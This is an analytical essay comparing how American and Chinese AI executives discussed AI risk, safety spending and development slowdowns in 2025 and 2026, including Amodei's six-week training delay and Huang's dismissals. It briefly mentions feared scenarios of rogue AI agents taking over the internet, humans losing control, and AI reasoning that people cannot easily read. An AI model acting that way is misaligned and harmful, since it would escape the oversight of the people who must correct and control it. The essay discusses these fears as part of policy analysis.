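American executives were already talking about AI's dangers in 2025. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that America should restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China. In April Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AGI was five to ten years away and that he worried about people misusing it and about keeping it under control. In June Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that developers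 should solve alignment and then make superintelligence widely available. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns and said Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced. In November Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it was vital for America to win by racing ahead.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he feared a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and offered evaluators access too. The previous month, OpenAI had said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

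Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk and Hassabis also endorsed Amodei's essay that day. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on stronger models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers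 from capabilities to safety.

| Speaker, 2025 and 2026 | Risk named | Safety money or staff | Safety restraint | Rivalry with China in these statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Loss of control, misuse | Outside evaluators, researchers moved to safety | Training delay, 14-day wait | Limits how far America can slow down |
| Altman | Misalignment | Outside evaluators | Backed a slower pace | None |
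| Hassabis | Loss of control, misuse | None | Backed a slower pace | None |
| Zuckerberg | Racing towards self-improvement | None | Delayed an agent by several months | None |
| Huang | Dismissed catastrophic risk | None | Only as advice to companies that feel out of control | A reason to race |

Four of the five Americans named a danger from AI's own behaviour, if Zuckerberg's concern about self-improvement counts, compared with five of the 14 Chinese leaders. Four of the five Americans supported or reported restraint for safety reasons, but none of the Chinese leaders did in the statements in the table. None of the Americans gave a safety budget in these statements either.

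The American sample has only five people, so each is 20% of it. They are also among the most famous people in the industry, and much of what they said comes from an autumn when AI safety dominated the American news. Limiting the Chinese table to September to December 2026 makes the comparison fairer and leaves four statements. Tang and Liu each name a harm in theirs, but still none of the four includes a safety restraint.

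No published study seems to count how often executives in both countries mention risk, safety spending or restraint. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that leaders of four companies, including Zhipu, had become more explicit about risks to human survival, but this is a general judgement, not a count of their statements.

### The American disagreement

Zuckerberg opposed the coordinated slowdown Amodei wanted, though he shared some of Amodei's concern. He thought each company had the responsibility and incentive to choose a safe pace for itself, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without asking others to do the same. But he also said companies should use most of their compute to serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

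Huang also rejected the concern, putting the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0% and saying the industry should go as fast as it could. A few weeks earlier, he had advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He accused AI leaders who spread doomsday stories of having "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

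Huang also objected to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, calling it unscientific and hurtful. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) points out that Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess". But by Huang's standard, a forecast of 0% needs evidence too. Huang also has an obvious commercial interest, since faster AI development sells more of Nvidia's chips.

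Amodei's critics make a similar charge against him. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's proposals would stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The charge is a fair reason to examine the proposals closely, but it doesn't explain the six-week delay well, because the delay hurt Anthropic itself.

Anthropic's delay may also have been too short to matter much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), of the same organisation, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

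### China as a reason to hurry

Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23% of that lead if Chinese companies continued at the same speed.

He therefore wants to lengthen the lead by denying China advanced chips. In January 2026 he argued that powerful AI would probably arrive within several years, while China was still several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued instead that slowing down would just let adversaries catch up.

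Lifland disagrees with both. He wants American companies to pause first, partly to convince China that they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would want them to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

In the 21 Chinese statements, no executive cites competition with America as a reason to skip safety work. Liang wanted to shorten the lag but did not discuss safety. Chinese companies may still be hurrying for competitive reasons. Zhu Wenjia feared that ByteDance would fall behind, and a company can cut back on testing without announcing it.

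### Who signed the international statements

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, signed it, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Musk also signed, but Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not.

Those three did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that May, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Chinese signatories included scientists such as Zeng Yi, but none of the company leaders in the table appears to have signed either document. Their absence is only weak evidence of indifference. Moonshot was founded the same month as the pause letter, and DeepSeek did not yet exist as a separate company. But Robin Li, Tang Jie, Zhang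 Peng and Yan Junjie were already running or advising AI companies and could have signed.

The pattern reversed in October 2025, when Zhang Peng signed the call for a conditional ban on superintelligence and none of the five Americans did. Judged by that letter alone, Chinese executives would seem more willing to accept restraint.

### Official limits on speech

Logogram writes that savvy people in China generally avoid expressing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines. This could explain why executives don't call for a slowdown. According to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, the official view is that Americans are welcome to slow down if their own AI frightens them, but China won't. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* contains only selected answers because the publisher considered parts of the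 leaked text sensitive.

Official limits explain silence about risk much less well. Logogram finds that Chinese experts have considerable leeway where top-level policy is unsettled. The Tsinghua professor Zhang Bo told the state-run conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. In 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli warned at the same conference that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years. By November 2026, even *Qiushi* was discussing human survival.

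Zhang Peng and Huang Tiejun both signed in support of a conditional halt, so that was also possible, though they may have had more freedom to do so than others.

### The position of a follower

A company that trails its rivals can expect them to encounter new dangers first. Rapley says that AI able to accelerate its own development without human direction doesn't appear imminent in China, which gives Chinese executives less reason to worry about it. Tang's statements fit this explanation. He named no danger in January 2026, but warned about human oversight in November, after Zhipu had built its "smallest loop" of self-improvement.

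Alibaba's record does not fit this argument. Rapley's article appeared on 23 September, one day after the company reported its Qwen3.8-Max experiment, and Wu's reported remarks that day contained no warning. Being behind also offers little protection against misuse, since criminals can use an open-weights model even if it is not the world's best.

Chinese companies' position as followers probably does more to explain why their executives don't call for a slowdown than why they are silent about risk. If these companies really are 6 to 12 months behind American ones, pausing on their own would do little to delay the most capable models.

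### The audience

American executives were addressing an unusually worried audience in September 2026. An Anthropic employee had just resigned with a public warning, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Chinese executives made most of their statements to investors, customers or other researchers.

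Chinese statements about risk also vary with the audience. MiniMax was more open about misaligned AI in its prospectus than Yan was on stage, and Yang and Tsai discussed catastrophe only because interviewers asked about it.

But the audience can't explain all the differences. Huang spoke to the same American public as Amodei and dismissed its fears. Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he had new shareholders to reassure. Wu raised the subject of danger himself in 2025, then dropped it.

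### Real differences of belief

Some Chinese leaders expect slower AI progress than Amodei does. Liang and Yao expect self-improvement to be gradual, and Tsai thinks AGI is far away. Either belief gives them less reason to call for an emergency slowdown. Beliefs matter among the Americans too, since Huang and Amodei live in the same country and disagree sharply.

The two groups don't seem to differ in whether they expect very capable AI. Wu predicts superintelligence, and Liang expects AI to develop its own successors. They may disagree with Amodei about how dangerous such systems would be, but their silence doesn't show that they do. It would be circular to infer from their silence that they are unworried, and then explain the silence by their lack of worry. Zhang Peng would also have seemed unworried if he hadn't signed the letter.

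### The thinner public record

*DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Liang has given "roughly two interviews in his life". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei published that essay on AI's risks in January 2026 alone. People who publish that much have many more chances to mention danger. Translations also omit some of the Chinese evidence. Someone who read only the shortened translation of the AGI-Next panel, which leaves out Lin's warning, would count four statements about loss of control instead of five.

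Missing text can't explain the whole difference, however. Yan's and Wu's 2025 keynotes and Zhu's 2026 speech are available in full, and the leaked record of Liang's meeting runs to 34,000 Chinese characters. None of these four texts contains a warning that people might lose control of AI. All four speakers chose their own subjects for most or all of the time, and they talked about AI that helps to build AI, surpasses humans, develops its successor or reasons in ways people can't easily read.
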